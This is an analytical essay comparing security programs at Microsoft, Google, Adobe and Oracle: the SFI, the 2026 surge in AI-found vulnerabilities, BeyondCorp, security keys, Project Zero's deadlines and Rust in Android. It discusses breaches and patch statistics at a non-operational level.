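Microsoft called the SFI the largest cybersecurity engineering project in history. Thurrott's article rejected that claim on the grounds that Microsoft had not halted development of its main products, as it did in 2002, and was rushing to add AI to everything. Microsoft's claim may well be true by engineering hours, but the article's criticism of its priorities is reasonable. A company as rich as Microsoft can pay for tens of thousands of engineer-years of security work without delaying any product, so the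 amount it spent doesn't show what its managers did when security and a release date conflicted.

### What Microsoft measured

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) gives the figures for July 2026. Phishing-resistant login checks, which a fake website cannot capture and reuse, covered 99.97% of the company's pairs of users and devices. Microsoft had removed 1.4 million unused apps, cut off public access to more than 732,000 resources, and isolated about a million resources on its network. More than 99% of full-time employees had completed the compulsory training.

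These figures all measure activity, but some are more informative than others. Training figures show only that people took a course. The login figure measures a protection that is in place, and the Russian hackers who read executives' email in 2023 got in through an account without a second login check. Removing unused apps and accounts also leaves attackers fewer ways in. But an attacker needs only one gap, and a percentage of users and devices may not count accounts that belong to no employee, such as the old test account used in the 2023 attack.

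The figures are also hard to compare from one report to the next. In April 2025 Microsoft said that phishing-resistant checks covered 92% of "employee productivity accounts". A later report counted pairs of users and devices instead of accounts. Coverage probably improved between the two reports, but the two percentages measure different things.

Microsoft also rates its own progress on the objectives. The table combines its April 2025 ratings with those in its *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) and *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026).

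| Report | At target | Nearing completion | Significant progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | None listed | 5 | 11 |
| November 2025 | None listed | 5 | 12 |
| July 2026 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

If there were still 28 objectives in July 2026, Microsoft had reached its target on three and had yet to make "significant progress" on ten, more than two years after setting up the six pillars. The slow pace is a mild reason to trust the ratings, since a company interested only in publicity would probably have reported more objectives as finished.

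The most important repair was to the signing keys. By September 2024 Microsoft had moved the keys for both its business and consumer logins into hardware and made their replacement automatic. It later moved the consumer signing service onto better protected machines. These changes make it much harder to steal a key or use an old one.

### Recall and the order to choose security

Less than three weeks after Nadella told staff to choose security over features, Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds so that users can search for anything they have seen. Security researchers who examined early versions found that Recall kept the text from the screenshots in a database that any malicious program running under the user's account could read. A thief could have taken months of messages, documents and bank statements from it.

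In June 2024 Microsoft announced that Recall would be off unless the user turned it on, would encrypt its data, and would require a face, fingerprint or PIN check before showing anything. It then withdrew Recall from the new computers due to go on sale that month. Most owners of those computers had to wait until April 2025 to get Recall.

Microsoft delayed a prominent AI feature by about ten months for security reasons, but only after outsiders had objected in public. Threat modeling under the SDL should have identified the same problem during design. Either nobody raised it or the people who did were overruled, and in both cases the team building the feature was not yet following the rule.

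### Two failures in 2025

At a hacking contest in Berlin in May 2025, a researcher demonstrated an attack on SharePoint Server, Microsoft's document-sharing software that customers run on their own machines. Microsoft released patches on 8 July, but they were incomplete, and attackers got around them. Microsoft began issuing better patches on 20 July. By then attackers had broken into hundreds of organizations, including the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons. They also copied cryptographic keys from the servers, so customers who installed the new patches without replacing their keys were still exposed.

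Microsoft released its first fix within about two months, which is not slow. The fix failed because it closed one route to the flaw and left a similar one open. The SDL's response phase is supposed to catch such related mistakes. SharePoint Server also shows the limits of the SFI's design, since better keys and logins inside Microsoft do little to protect a customer running Microsoft's software on its own servers.

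The other failure was in Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud login system. Dirk-jan Mollema, a Dutch security researcher, found an old interface that accepted certain tokens without properly checking which customer they came from. He could have posed as any user, including an administrator, at almost any organization that used Entra. He reported the flaw to Microsoft in July 2025. The company fixed it within days and found no sign that anyone had exploited it.

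The flaw Mollema found closely resembles the faulty token check behind the 2023 email theft, and preventing such mistakes was among the first aims of the SFI. Three months before Mollema's report, Microsoft had announced that a single, hardened software library was checking 90% of the Entra tokens for its own apps. The old interface may or may not have belonged to the other 10%, but its faulty check was enough to put nearly every customer at risk.

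The quick repair is some evidence that the SFI worked, since it aimed to speed up this kind of response. Microsoft was also lucky that an honest researcher found the flaw first.

### The counts for 2024 and 2025

BeyondTrust, which sells access-control software, counts Microsoft's vulnerabilities each year. According to its *2026 Microsoft Vulnerabilities Report* (2026), the total fell from 1,360 in 2024 to 1,273 in 2025, while the number Microsoft rated critical doubled from 78 to 157.

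Neither change is a good measure of the SFI. The fall in the total comes from the Edge browser, whose count dropped from 292 to 50. If BeyondTrust counted each Edge flaw once, the total for everything else rose from 1,068 to 1,223.

Critical flaws doubled under Microsoft's own rating system, which rates a flaw by the worst that could happen if somebody exploited it. Under CVSS, the number barely changed, going from 39 to 42. Critical flaws in Azure and the business software Dynamics 365 rose from four to 37, which accounts for much of the increase. In mid-2024 Microsoft had started to publish CVEs for critical cloud flaws even when customers had nothing to install, as the Review Board had asked. The first full year under that policy was 2025, so part of the rise probably comes from Microsoft disclosing more.

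BeyondTrust offers two readings of the stable total. Microsoft may be doing well to hold it steady while adding so much new software, or the total should have fallen by now, given how much Microsoft has spent. The numbers fit both readings because they don't measure how hard people were looking for vulnerabilities.

### The AI search of 2026

In 2026 people began searching much harder for vulnerabilities. Microsoft's main new tool, codenamed MDASH, combines more than 100 AI agents. Some search the code for possible flaws, others argue over whether each one is real, and a third group tries to build an input that triggers it. In May, Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) announced that MDASH had helped researchers find 16 new vulnerabilities in Windows networking and login code, four of them critical.

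Microsoft also ran MDASH on older versions of a heavily reviewed Windows component, and it found 96% of the 28 vulnerabilities Microsoft had confirmed there over five years. That result may overstate MDASH's ability, since its designers had studied past vulnerabilities and their patches when they built the agents. The 16 new flaws are better evidence because nobody had known about them.

By June, according to Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026), security teams were using the system on the innermost parts of Windows, on Azure and on identity software. In July, Microsoft's *Evolving Windows vulnerability management to meet the speed of AI-powered discovery* (2026) warned customers to expect larger updates. The number of published flaws jumped that month. KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) counted every entry in Microsoft's update data for 2026 up to 30 November and compared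 the results with the same months of 2025.

| Period | Published, 2025 | Published, 2026 | Marked exploited, 2025 | Marked exploited, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | 580 | 845 | 19 | 13 |
| July to November | 598 | 4,707 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 1,178 | 5,552 | 23 | 21 |

The number rated critical also rose, from 149 to 628. Microsoft attributed the growth to AI when it released the July patches, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches a Record 570 Security Flaws* (2026).

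MDASH is only part of the explanation. Windows Central's *Windows 11's massive July 2026 update* (2026) notes that Microsoft never credited it with all of that month's flaws. Outsiders were also using AI. Dustin Childs, the former response-center employee, now works for the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to software makers. He said in April that the number of reports it received had roughly tripled, according to CRN's *Microsoft Discloses ‘Monstrous’ Number Of Bugs As AI Discoveries Surge*.

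A lower threshold for what counts as a vulnerability could also have raised the numbers, but Microsoft's response center wrote in *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (May 2026) that it was not changing its criteria for deciding which flaws needed a fix. It also reported that Microsoft's own staff had found a larger share of the flaws than in earlier months.

### Why the totals differ

Patch Tuesday is the day each month when Microsoft releases most of its security fixes. News outlets often publish different totals for the same release.

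| 2026 release | Lower count | Higher count | Whole month, Microsoft's own flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 570 | 622 | 662 |
| September | 972 | 974 | 998 |
| October | 1,408 | 1,413 | 1,475 |
| November | 1,093 | 1,235 | 1,115 |

The counts in the last column are from KBY Technologies, which included flaws Microsoft published on other days of the month. KBY left out flaws in other companies' code, such as Chrome and Linux, which Microsoft also lists because its products use that code. Those flaws probably explain why *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws* (Muncaster, 2026) gave a higher November total than KBY's count for the entire month. For July, CyberScoop reported 622 flaws and Krebs on Security reported 570.

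Browser flaws can greatly change a monthly patch count. Adam Barnett of the security company Rapid7 told SiliconANGLE (2026) that in June Microsoft patched 360 of them on top of its Patch Tuesday total. There were so many that Microsoft's update guide stopped listing flaws from Chromium, the Google project on which Edge is built. Anyone comparing June with an earlier month has to check whether both counts include browser flaws.

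In October 2026 Microsoft also began sorting flaws into "risk cohorts" to help customers decide what to patch first. Childs welcomed this in Zero Day Initiative's *The October 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) as a return of the old security bulletins. Each flaw keeps its own CVE, so the cohorts don't affect the flaw totals unless people start counting cohorts instead.

*Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday* (Otto, 2026) reports 1,094 CVEs in Microsoft's official list for the November release, one more than most other counts. An analyst at the security company Tenable put the year's total by then at more than 5,160, according to *Microsoft’s Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row* (Greig, 2026). That is somewhat below KBY's 5,552, which covers three more weeks and the flaws published between monthly releases. By any of these counts,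 Microsoft published more than four times as many vulnerabilities as in 2025.

### What the new flaws imply about the SDL

In 2026, AI tools found thousands of vulnerabilities in Microsoft's code. Microsoft had written much of that code under the SDL and had put the rest through later reviews. It wrote that AI was finding more problems in code its staff had "already studied closely", and that most were of well-understood kinds. SDL training, code review and static analysis were supposed to catch such mistakes.

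Some of the products with the most new flaws, including SQL Server and Office, were once the SDL's best examples. In the first eleven months of 2026, KBY Technologies counted 151 flaws in SQL Server, 259 in Excel and 195 in Word. These products have grown since their early successes, and some of the flaws are surely in newer code. But the newer code went through the SDL from the beginning, so its flaws still count against the SDL.

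One flaw in Windows networking code helps to explain how so many flaws went undetected. It involved six files, and the clearest sign of it was that another part of the same program handled the same situation correctly. A reviewer reading one file at a time would have seen nothing wrong. A human expert could have made the comparison, but Windows is too large for any company to have experts compare every part with every other part.

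The SDL may have prevented many flaws, but the 2026 figures can't show whether it did, because they include no comparable product developed without it. AI search also produced record numbers of fixes in Firefox and Chrome. The new counts show that Microsoft's totals in earlier years were low largely because search effort was limited, and that many flaws remained.

Microsoft argues, correctly, that larger updates are "evidence that defenders are getting better at identifying and addressing issues". Finding a flaw before attackers do is better than leaving it in place, but customers had been running the flawed software until it was fixed, some of it probably for many years.

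Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft's Patching*, expects the counts to keep rising as AI improves and then to fall as the tools run out of flaws to find. If the counts fall while Microsoft keeps up the search, that would be much stronger evidence of secure software than the low counts of the past. The count dropped from 1,475 flaws in October to 1,115 in November, but one month's drop is not enough to tell whether the expected decline has begun.

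### Whether attackers exploited more of them

Microsoft marked 21 of the flaws it published from January to November 2026 as exploited, about as many as the 23 a year earlier. The share fell from one in 51 to one in 264, mostly because Microsoft published far more flaws.

The yearly totals don't show a change within the year. The number of exploited flaws fell from 19 to 13 in the first half, but doubled from four to eight in the months of heavy AI search. With numbers this small, a rise at least that large would happen by chance about one time in five, so it is too early to say whether the large number of patches helped attackers.

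CISA keeps its own list of exploited vulnerabilities and also adds older flaws when it learns of attacks on them. According to KBY Technologies, CISA added 34 Microsoft entries from January to November 2024, 38 in the same months of 2025, and 41 in 2026. These counts suggest a slow increase, although Microsoft's own labels suggest a slight fall. In September, CyberScoop quoted Childs as saying he had not yet seen a rise in active exploits to match the number of flaws.

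By November he was warning readers of his blog, in words Otto quotes, that the low number of zero-days did not mean less exploitation. AI is better at working out an attack from a published patch than at finding new flaws in software whose source code is secret. Schneier likewise expects attackers to turn patches into working attacks as soon as the patches come out. If so, more of the harm will fall on customers who install patches late, and Microsoft's "exploited" label may miss some of it.

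Microsoft's record looks better when compared with the rest of the industry's. By Google's count, exploited vulnerabilities rose sharply across all software makers in 2026, while both counts for Microsoft stayed nearly flat. But attackers may have preferred other targets. Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti said that 44% of the year's exploited vulnerabilities were in internet-facing network devices and tools for remote access and IT management, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026).

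Even a perfect count of exploited flaws would not show how many people each one harmed. KBY's table lists only one exploited Microsoft flaw for July 2025, when attackers broke into hundreds of organizations through SharePoint. Attackers exploited three more SharePoint flaws in 2026, and one in AD FS, the login product that Andrew Harris had warned about.

### New leaders and job cuts

In February 2026 Nadella replaced Bell, who had started the SFI, with Hayete Gallot, a Google Cloud executive who had earlier held engineering and sales posts at Microsoft. Bell moved to a job in engineering quality. In *Updates in two of our core priorities*, Nadella told staff that he and Bell had planned the change for some time because Bell wanted to return to hands-on engineering. He credited Bell with rallying the company behind the SFI, but described Microsoft's current progress in security in terms of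 products and customer growth.

Later in the year, Gallot replaced several of Bell's senior managers and oversaw the loss of hundreds of security jobs, according to reporting by The Information cited in People Matters' *Microsoft replaces security leaders weeks after announcing 4,800 layoffs*. Those who left included Joy Chik, who had run Microsoft's identity products. Gallot's reported priorities were an AI security assistant, AI tools that search code for vulnerabilities, and products for monitoring AI agents.

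The situation resembles 2014, when Microsoft closed the Trustworthy Computing group during a round of layoffs. Bell's division both protected Microsoft and sold security products to others, and the products bring in revenue. A new chief who concentrates on products could let the internal work slip without deciding to.

The evidence for such a decline is weak so far. The account of the job cuts is secondhand, and it does not separate people who protected Microsoft's own systems from people who built or sold products. AI code search also serves both kinds of work. Microsoft continued to publish SFI reports after Bell left. In July 2026 it made the move to quantum-resistant encryption one of the program's measured requirements, aiming to convert its critical products by 2029.

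## Google's changes after the 2009 intrusion

In December 2009 Google found that attackers had broken into its corporate network. Over the next several years it rebuilt how employees log in and reach internal systems. It also set up a research team that publishes vulnerabilities in other companies' software on a fixed schedule, and it began writing new parts of Android, its phone operating system, in Rust. Google made these changes one at a time, without halting development as Microsoft had.

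### Operation Aurora and the trusted office network

The intrusion became known as Operation Aurora. In a January 2010 statement, excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *A new approach to China*, Google traced the attack to China and said a main goal was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. Google believed the attackers had failed to do so, but they did steal intellectual property (Villeneuve, 2010, *Google's New Approach*). More than twenty other US companies had also been attacked, according to Google (2010).

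Like most companies, Google relied on a firewall around its office network. A computer inside could reach internal services directly. Employees elsewhere used a virtual private network (VPN), which connects a distant computer as though it were in the office. Ward (2014) noted in *BeyondCorp* that an attacker who gets past the firewall has fairly easy access to everything behind it.

Google called the replacement BeyondCorp. The BeyondCorp web page *A New Approach to Enterprise Security* traces the project to Aurora. Google's own history, *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams, 2019), doesn't mention the attack. It dates Google's dissatisfaction with the old model to 2011 and gives several reasons: more employees were working outside the office, VPNs were awkward on smartphones, contractors in the office needed only a few services, and people kept bringing compromised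 laptops inside the firewall. The intrusion probably made the project more urgent, but Google also expected BeyondCorp to make its staff more productive.

### How BeyondCorp works and how long it took

Under BeyondCorp, a computer gets no special access from being in a Google office. Google gives each computer it manages a digital certificate that identifies it. When an employee opens an internal application, the request goes first to a server called an access proxy. The proxy identifies the employee and the device, then checks whether that person may use the application from that device. It repeats these checks for every request, encrypts the traffic and keeps a log. An attacker who takes over a laptop can still misuse whatever its owner is allowed to open, but can no longer reach other systems merely by being on the same network.

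*Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) describes how Google moved its computers in stages to a new network with no direct access to the company's servers. Before moving a computer, Google ran a simulator that recorded which of its connections the new network would block. If it would block none, Google moved the computer automatically, and more than half of the company's computers had moved within a year of that process starting. Later, Google put every computer on the new network unless its user's job depended on an application that didn't yet work there.

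The preparation took much longer. Google spent years installing the certificates and network checks, and several more before it could base access on what it knew about each device. Peck and colleagues give no total cost. By their rough estimate, the time employees saved by not using a VPN easily outweighed the cost, but they ran the project and don't show the calculation. They report that BeyondCorp caused 0.3% of the issues reaching Google's support staff, down from 0.8% at first.

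The last part of the move went badly for a while. *BeyondCorp and the long tail of Zero Trust* (Gonçalves, O'Malley and colleagues, 2023) reports that management support waned after the main rollout succeeded. The remaining work was underfunded, and Google turned off the analysis that had identified incompatible applications. Employees could exempt themselves by choosing from a list of known problem cases, and groups of up to thousands of people, whose work included financial operations and physical security, stayed on the old network.

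A team with fixed deadlines and help from senior managers eventually moved most of these groups. In June 2023, twelve years after Google decided the old model was a problem, some specialized work still depended on the VPN. Google's managers had lost interest in unfinished security work, much as Microsoft's had lost interest in automating its key rotation, but only after most of Google's staff had moved to the safer system.

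### Security keys

Google's employees used to log in with a password and a one-time code. These codes offer limited protection against phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into logging in on a fake page. The page can pass the password and code to the real site within seconds. In early 2017 Google began requiring all employees to use physical security keys, small devices that plug into a computer.

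*Security Keys*, by Lang, Czeskis and colleagues, explains how these devices prevent phishing. When an employee registers a device with a website, the device creates a pair of linked cryptographic keys for that site alone and gives the site the public one. At each login the site sends a random challenge, which the browser passes to the device along with the address of the site it is actually connected to. If the address matches the registered one and the employee touches the device, the device signs the challenge with the private key, and the site checks the signature. On a fake page the address doesn't match, so the device won't sign, and an employee fooled by the page has no code to give away.

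In July 2018 Google told KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that nobody had successfully phished any of its more than 85,000 employees on their work accounts since it began requiring physical security keys. This is better evidence than a fall in vulnerabilities because it measures the harm that the keys were supposed to prevent. It also depends much less on how hard people look for flaws, since criminals and foreign governments had strong reasons to keep trying. The keys also offer a specific explanation for the result, because they block a step that phishing needs.

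The result has limits. Google didn't publish how many accounts it had lost to phishing before. If it had been losing three every eighteen months, a run of eighteen months without a loss would happen by chance about 5% of the time. A spokesperson said there had been no "reported or confirmed" takeovers, which leaves out any that Google missed. The claim covers only the period up to July 2018. The devices also don't stop malicious software on an employee's computer from using an account while the employee is logged in, although they make it harder for the attacker to return later from another machine.

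The devices also saved time. Lang and colleagues studied an earlier stage, when more than 50,000 employees had them, and found that people logged in faster with the devices than with codes. About 3% of logins with codes failed, while none with the devices did. Google's support staff estimated that the switch saved them thousands of hours a year. Each device cost about as much as the gadget it replaced, though employees needed two on average. Microsoft was still extending similar protection to its staff in 2025, eight years after Google required the devices.

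### Project Zero's deadline

Google's Project Zero team looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, including Google's own. For more than a decade before the team existed, Google's researchers had let software makers decide when to publish flaws. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019). The team therefore gives the maker 90 days to release a patch, then publishes the technical details whether or not customers are protected.

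A company that ignores the deadline leaves its customers exposed to a published flaw, and everyone can see who is responsible. Project Zero answers the objection that publication helps attackers by saying that it rarely has to publish an unfixed flaw, and that one flaw is usually only part of a working attack. By July 2025, it had published 95 of 2,131 flaws (4.5%) without a patch. It also says that one company responded 40% faster over seven years to reports about the same product, and that another issued security updates twice as regularly as before.

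The table combines averages from Schoen (2022) with averages calculated from Project Zero's public lists of recent reports.

| Flaws reported | Number in the average | Average days to fix |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 199 | 67 |
| 2020 | 87 | 54 |
| 2021 | 63 | 52 |
| June to December 2025 | 37 | 81 |
| January to 3 November 2026 | 57 | 48 |

The improvement from 2019 to 2021 is modest, and some of it may come from which targets Project Zero's researchers chose, since companies' repair times differ a great deal. Over those three years, the Linux kernel's developers took 25 days on average to fix a reported bug, Google 44, Apple 69 and Microsoft 83. Schoen suspected that Microsoft's monthly patch schedule slowed it down. The figures are also weak evidence of how companies treat other people's reports. Project Zero acknowledges that some companies put its reports first at the expense of reports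 without a deadline.

The 2026 average is too low because it leaves out flaws that nobody has fixed yet. On 3 November, 44 unfixed flaws were still within the deadline and six were past it. Including those six at their age on that date raises the average to 61 days.

Five of the six overdue flaws were in Google's own Android or Pixel phones, and three of those had gone unfixed for more than seven months. The slowest fixes on Project Zero's list in 2025 were also for Pixel phones, where three flaws in a component called BigWave took about 200 days each. Google holds its own products to the same deadline as everyone else's, but that pressure hasn't always been enough to make it meet the deadline.

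Project Zero has recently changed its disclosure rules twice. In July 2025 it began announcing its reports of flaws within about a week of making them, naming the company and product but giving no technical details. Willis (2025) explained that this was meant to help companies that build on someone else's code. A phone maker, for instance, may not know that its chip supplier has a fix it should be shipping.

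The second change, a response to AI, removed a delay before publication. Until November 2026, if a company patched a flaw by the deadline, Project Zero waited 30 days after the patch to publish the details, so that customers had time to install the patch. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, argues that this delay no longer protects anyone, because attackers can use AI to work out a flaw from the patch almost immediately. Project Zero now publishes every flaw 90 days after reporting it, except those that attackers are already using, which it publishes after seven days. The 90-day period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Project Zero has made five exceptions to its rules in 12 years, according to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

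Companies told Project Zero that cutting the deadline immediately would expose users while companies were still learning to patch faster. They also worried that engineers would fix the flaws Project Zero reported ahead of more serious ones, and that some companies would stop trying to meet a deadline they considered impossible. The 2026 record partly supports these concerns. Of the 57 fixed flaws, developers repaired 36 within 60 days but only 19 within 30, though they had 90 days and no particular reason to finish in 30.

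### New Android code in Rust

Android had the same problem as Microsoft's products, where about 70% of vulnerabilities were memory-safety flaws. To add fewer new ones, Google writes more and more of Android's new low-level code in Rust, whose compiler rejects most of the mistakes that cause these flaws. Most of the old C and C++ code remains, and engineers fix its flaws as people find them.

This can work without a rewrite because flaws in old code gradually run out. In Ozment and Schechter's OpenBSD data, reports of old flaws fell at a rate that would halve them about every three and a half years. Suppose a product has 1,000 memory-safety flaws, people find them at that rate, and programmers writing in C++ add new ones as fast as the old ones are found. The table shows what happens if the programmers write some or all of their new code in Rust instead, assuming that Rust code has no such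 flaws.

| New code in Rust | Flaws at the start | After 3.5 years | After 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Half | 1,000 | 750 | 625 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 250 |

In the last row, three-quarters of the flaws are gone after seven years even though nobody has rewritten any old code. Rewriting all the old code would remove the rest, but it would take years and introduce other kinds of mistakes. Google has replaced old code selectively. In its Chromium browser project, for example, it replaced the components that read PNG images, JSON data and web fonts with memory-safe versions because they handle data from untrusted sources.

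The approach also addresses a weakness in ordinary secure-development programs, which rely on trained programmers and reviewers to keep flaws out of new code. A compiler checks every line each time the code is compiled, even if the programmer has forgotten the training.

*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory-safety flaws fell from more than 70% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to under 20% in 2025. The share has been below 70% every year since 2022. The number of these flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025).

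Rust can't account for all of the drop in Android's memory-safety flaws from 223 to 50 in five years. Even if Android had added no unsafe code, its existing flaws would have had to halve every 2.3 years. Google's engineers were still adding far more C++ than Rust in 2022, and Rust only slightly overtook C++ in 2025. Either Android's old flaws declined faster than OpenBSD's, or other work contributed, such as better testing and the use of Java and Kotlin, which are also memory-safe.

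A drop in search effort is a less convincing explanation for the decline in Android's memory-safety flaws. If researchers had lost interest in Android, they should have found fewer flaws of every kind, and the share involving memory safety would have stayed about the same. That share would be misleading only if researchers had turned away from memory-safety flaws in particular. But these figures predate the AI search of 2026, which found long-hidden bugs in Firefox. If AI search finds similar bugs in Android's old C++, both the number and the share of memory-safety flaws could rise for a time, even while new code is getting safer.

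### Flaws per million lines

Vander Stoep also compares Android's Rust code with its C and C++. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical figure of about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++, so he describes the reduction as more than a thousandfold.

An estimate based on one flaw is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval goes up to about 5.6 flaws, or 1.1 per million lines, which is still 900 times lower than for C and C++. The comparison also favors Rust because people have had less time to find flaws in the newer Rust code, and researchers may not search it for mistakes they expect the compiler to have caught. If, for these reasons, people have found only a tenth of the flaws they would have found in Rust code as old and as thoroughly searched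 as the C++, the upper estimate becomes 11 per million lines, about 90 times lower than the historical figure for C and C++. The thousandfold claim is therefore uncertain, but the difference is still very large.

About 4% of the Rust code, some 200,000 lines, is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer can do things the compiler normally forbids. If those lines had as many memory-safety flaws per line as Android's historical C++, they alone would contain about 200. Even with a tenth as much searching, people should have found around 20.

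The one flaw was in CrabbyAVIF, a program for reading images. Android's memory allocator, which assigns memory to programs, puts guard areas around large blocks. These would have turned an attack into a crash, as /GS did for the Blaster worm on Windows Server 2003. Google found the flaw partly because of crashes caused by the guard areas.

Rust doesn't prevent logic errors. Microsoft's mail system accepted tokens signed with the wrong key, an error that could have occurred in any language.

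### Effects on Android's engineers

Google had expected Rust to improve security, but it also found that Rust changes were easier to handle. They needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes of similar size. For medium and large changes, engineers reverted Rust code about a quarter as often as C++ code. A reverted change can hold up other teams and lead to an investigation, so the lower revert rate probably saves more time than the faster reviews.

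Vander Stoep compared only changes by Google's Android engineers, many of whom write both languages, and Rust's advantage in revisions had held since 2023. But the work was not assigned at random. C++ changes are more likely to involve old, tangled code that is hard to modify in any language, while Rust is more common in new components. Engineers who choose Rust early may also be better than average. Some of the saving therefore comes from working on newer code, and that part would shrink as the Rust code ages.

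Google also had to pay for training and new tools, and at first few reviewers knew Rust well. Vander Stoep thinks growing expertise explains why Rust reviews became faster between 2023 and 2024. He gives no figure for the cost of the switch, so it isn't possible to say when it paid for itself.

### Why the changes lasted

Most of these changes became the default, so keeping them took little effort. Once new employees received only security keys, going back to codes would have required someone to propose it, buy the equipment and justify accepting the risk of phishing again. Rust code stays in Rust unless somebody rewrites it. Project Zero's deadline takes effect without a meeting, and under the latest policy the team no longer has to agree with a company on whether a flaw is fixed before publishing.

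After managers lost interest in the BeyondCorp program, the employees Google had already moved to the new network stayed on it because their computers now connected there. Moving the remaining groups still took work, and that work stalled.

It also helped that employees liked the faster logins and being able to work remotely without a VPN, which gave them a reason besides security to defend the new systems. Google itself received the savings and would have suffered directly from a break-in, whereas much of the benefit of Microsoft's SDL went to customers.

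Google's managers rarely had to choose between these changes and a product launch. Critical teams could postpone their move to BeyondCorp, and Android's engineers could keep using C++ where Rust didn't suit. These exceptions made the changes easier to accept, but they also leave little evidence of what Google would have done if a security requirement had delayed an important release while a competitor was ahead.

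## Adobe, Oracle and Zoom

Adobe, Oracle and Zoom each moved engineers from new features to security after public criticism. They published much less about the results than Microsoft did, and they did not announce how much they spent. The best evidence is how long their products were delayed and what attackers and outside researchers managed to do afterward.

### Adobe's repairs to Reader

In early 2009, attackers were taking over computers with malicious PDF files that exploited flaws in Adobe Reader, the company's free PDF viewer. They used one flaw for at least two months before Adobe fixed it, according to eWeek, and the first patch did not cover every version. Two more flaws became public in April. Brad Arkin, Adobe's director for product security, acknowledged in Computerwoche's *Facing criticism, Adobe rethinks PDF security* that complaints about the slow fix had led Adobe to review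 its practices.

Adobe already had a secure-development program much like Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), with threat modeling, code review and fuzzing. In Help Net Security's *Adobe Reader and Acrobat security initiative*, Arkin explained that the program had worked for new code but "did not fully address problems in the existing code base". Adobe's engineers then went back through the riskiest old code and tightened the checks on incoming data, even where they had found no flaw. Old code was evidently a large part of Reader's problem, as it was for OpenBSD and Firefox.

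Adobe Reader did about as well as PowerPoint, which had been through the SDL, in Charlie Miller's 2010 fuzzing test. This is weaker evidence against the SDL than it seems, because Reader had been through a similar program at Adobe.

Adobe promised faster fixes and quarterly patches timed to Microsoft's Patch Tuesday. It patched the April flaws in two weeks, across 17 versions and 32 languages. The first quarterly update, on 9 June 2009, fixed 13 critical flaws (Prince, 2009, *Adobe Plugs 13 Security Holes in Critical Update*). DShield's *Adobe June Black Tuesday upgrades* reports that the update also fixed unlisted problems Adobe had found itself, so 13 is an undercount. Adobe dropped the quarterly schedule in 2012 and went back to releasing updates as needed.

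Both of the recent zero-days involved JavaScript, which lets a PDF run small programs, and Adobe had advised users to switch it off until a patch was ready. But Arkin refused to turn it off by default because business customers depended on it, Computerwoche reported. The SDL's rule on default features would have supported turning it off, since most people who open a PDF only want to read it.

### The Reader X sandbox

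Reader X, released in November 2010, did its risky work in a sandbox. According to McAfee, it had two processes, a "renderer" with few privileges that draws the document and a "broker" with more. The renderer also reads the file and runs any JavaScript in it, according to Threatpost. To do something it isn't allowed to do itself, such as saving a file, the renderer sends a request to the broker, which checks it against a list of rules. An attacker who takes over the renderer still needs another flaw, in the broker or in Windows, to install a program on the computer. Adobe could therefore leave JavaScript on and limit the damage it might do.

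The first known attacks to escape the sandbox came in February 2013, more than two years later, according to Dark Reading's *Adobe Zero-Day Attack Bypasses Sandbox*. The attackers e-mailed PDFs that combined two previously unknown flaws, and the attack worked even on a fully patched Windows 7 computer. SecurityWeek described it as sophisticated and aimed at a few high-profile targets. Adobe told customers to switch on Reader's stricter mode, which was off by default. Lemos (2013) reported in *Cyber-Attack Dodges Sandbox to Hit Adobe Reader, Windows XP* that attackers escaped the sandbox again late that year by pairing a Reader flaw with one in Windows XP.

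Two years without a known escape is a good result for such a popular target. Attackers may have had less need to escape the sandbox because they could still use ordinary flaws against people running older versions without one. Some escapes may also have gone unnoticed. Still, needing a second flaw made attacks harder, which fits with attackers saving the 2013 exploit for a small number of valuable targets.

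### Flash Player under the same program

Flash Player, also made by Adobe, ran animations, video and games inside web pages. Adobe's secure-development program covered it too, and Adobe and the browser makers eventually put it in sandboxes, but attackers kept finding ways to exploit it. In July 2015 somebody published files stolen from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company. The files revealed unpatched Flash flaws, which criminals were using within days. Attackers were still exploiting new flaws in 2018, after Adobe had announced that it would retire Flash. Adobe ended support on 31 December 2020.

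This is not a clean test of Adobe's program, because the 2009 push covered only Reader and its paid version, Acrobat. But the larger difference was probably what the products were for. A person has to open a malicious PDF, while a Flash program could start as soon as someone visited a page, even from an advertisement on a respectable site. Flash existed to run programs written by strangers, so Adobe could make each part of it safer but could not remove that exposure without removing the reason people installed it. The problem ended when browsers could play video and animation without Flash.

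### Java in the browser and the delay of Java 8

In 2010 Oracle acquired the Java programming language, which had a browser plug-in that, like Flash, ran programs from web pages. For several years Java was among the most attacked software, according to Kerner's *Oracle Settles With FTC Over Java Security Updates* (2015). In spring 2012 a malicious program called Flashback infected about 600,000 Macs through a Java flaw. Oracle had already patched the flaw, but Apple, which then distributed Java for the Mac, had not. In January 2013 the US government advised people to disable Java in their browsers because of another flaw, and in February Facebook and Apple disclosed that attackers had used the plug-in to get into employees' computers.

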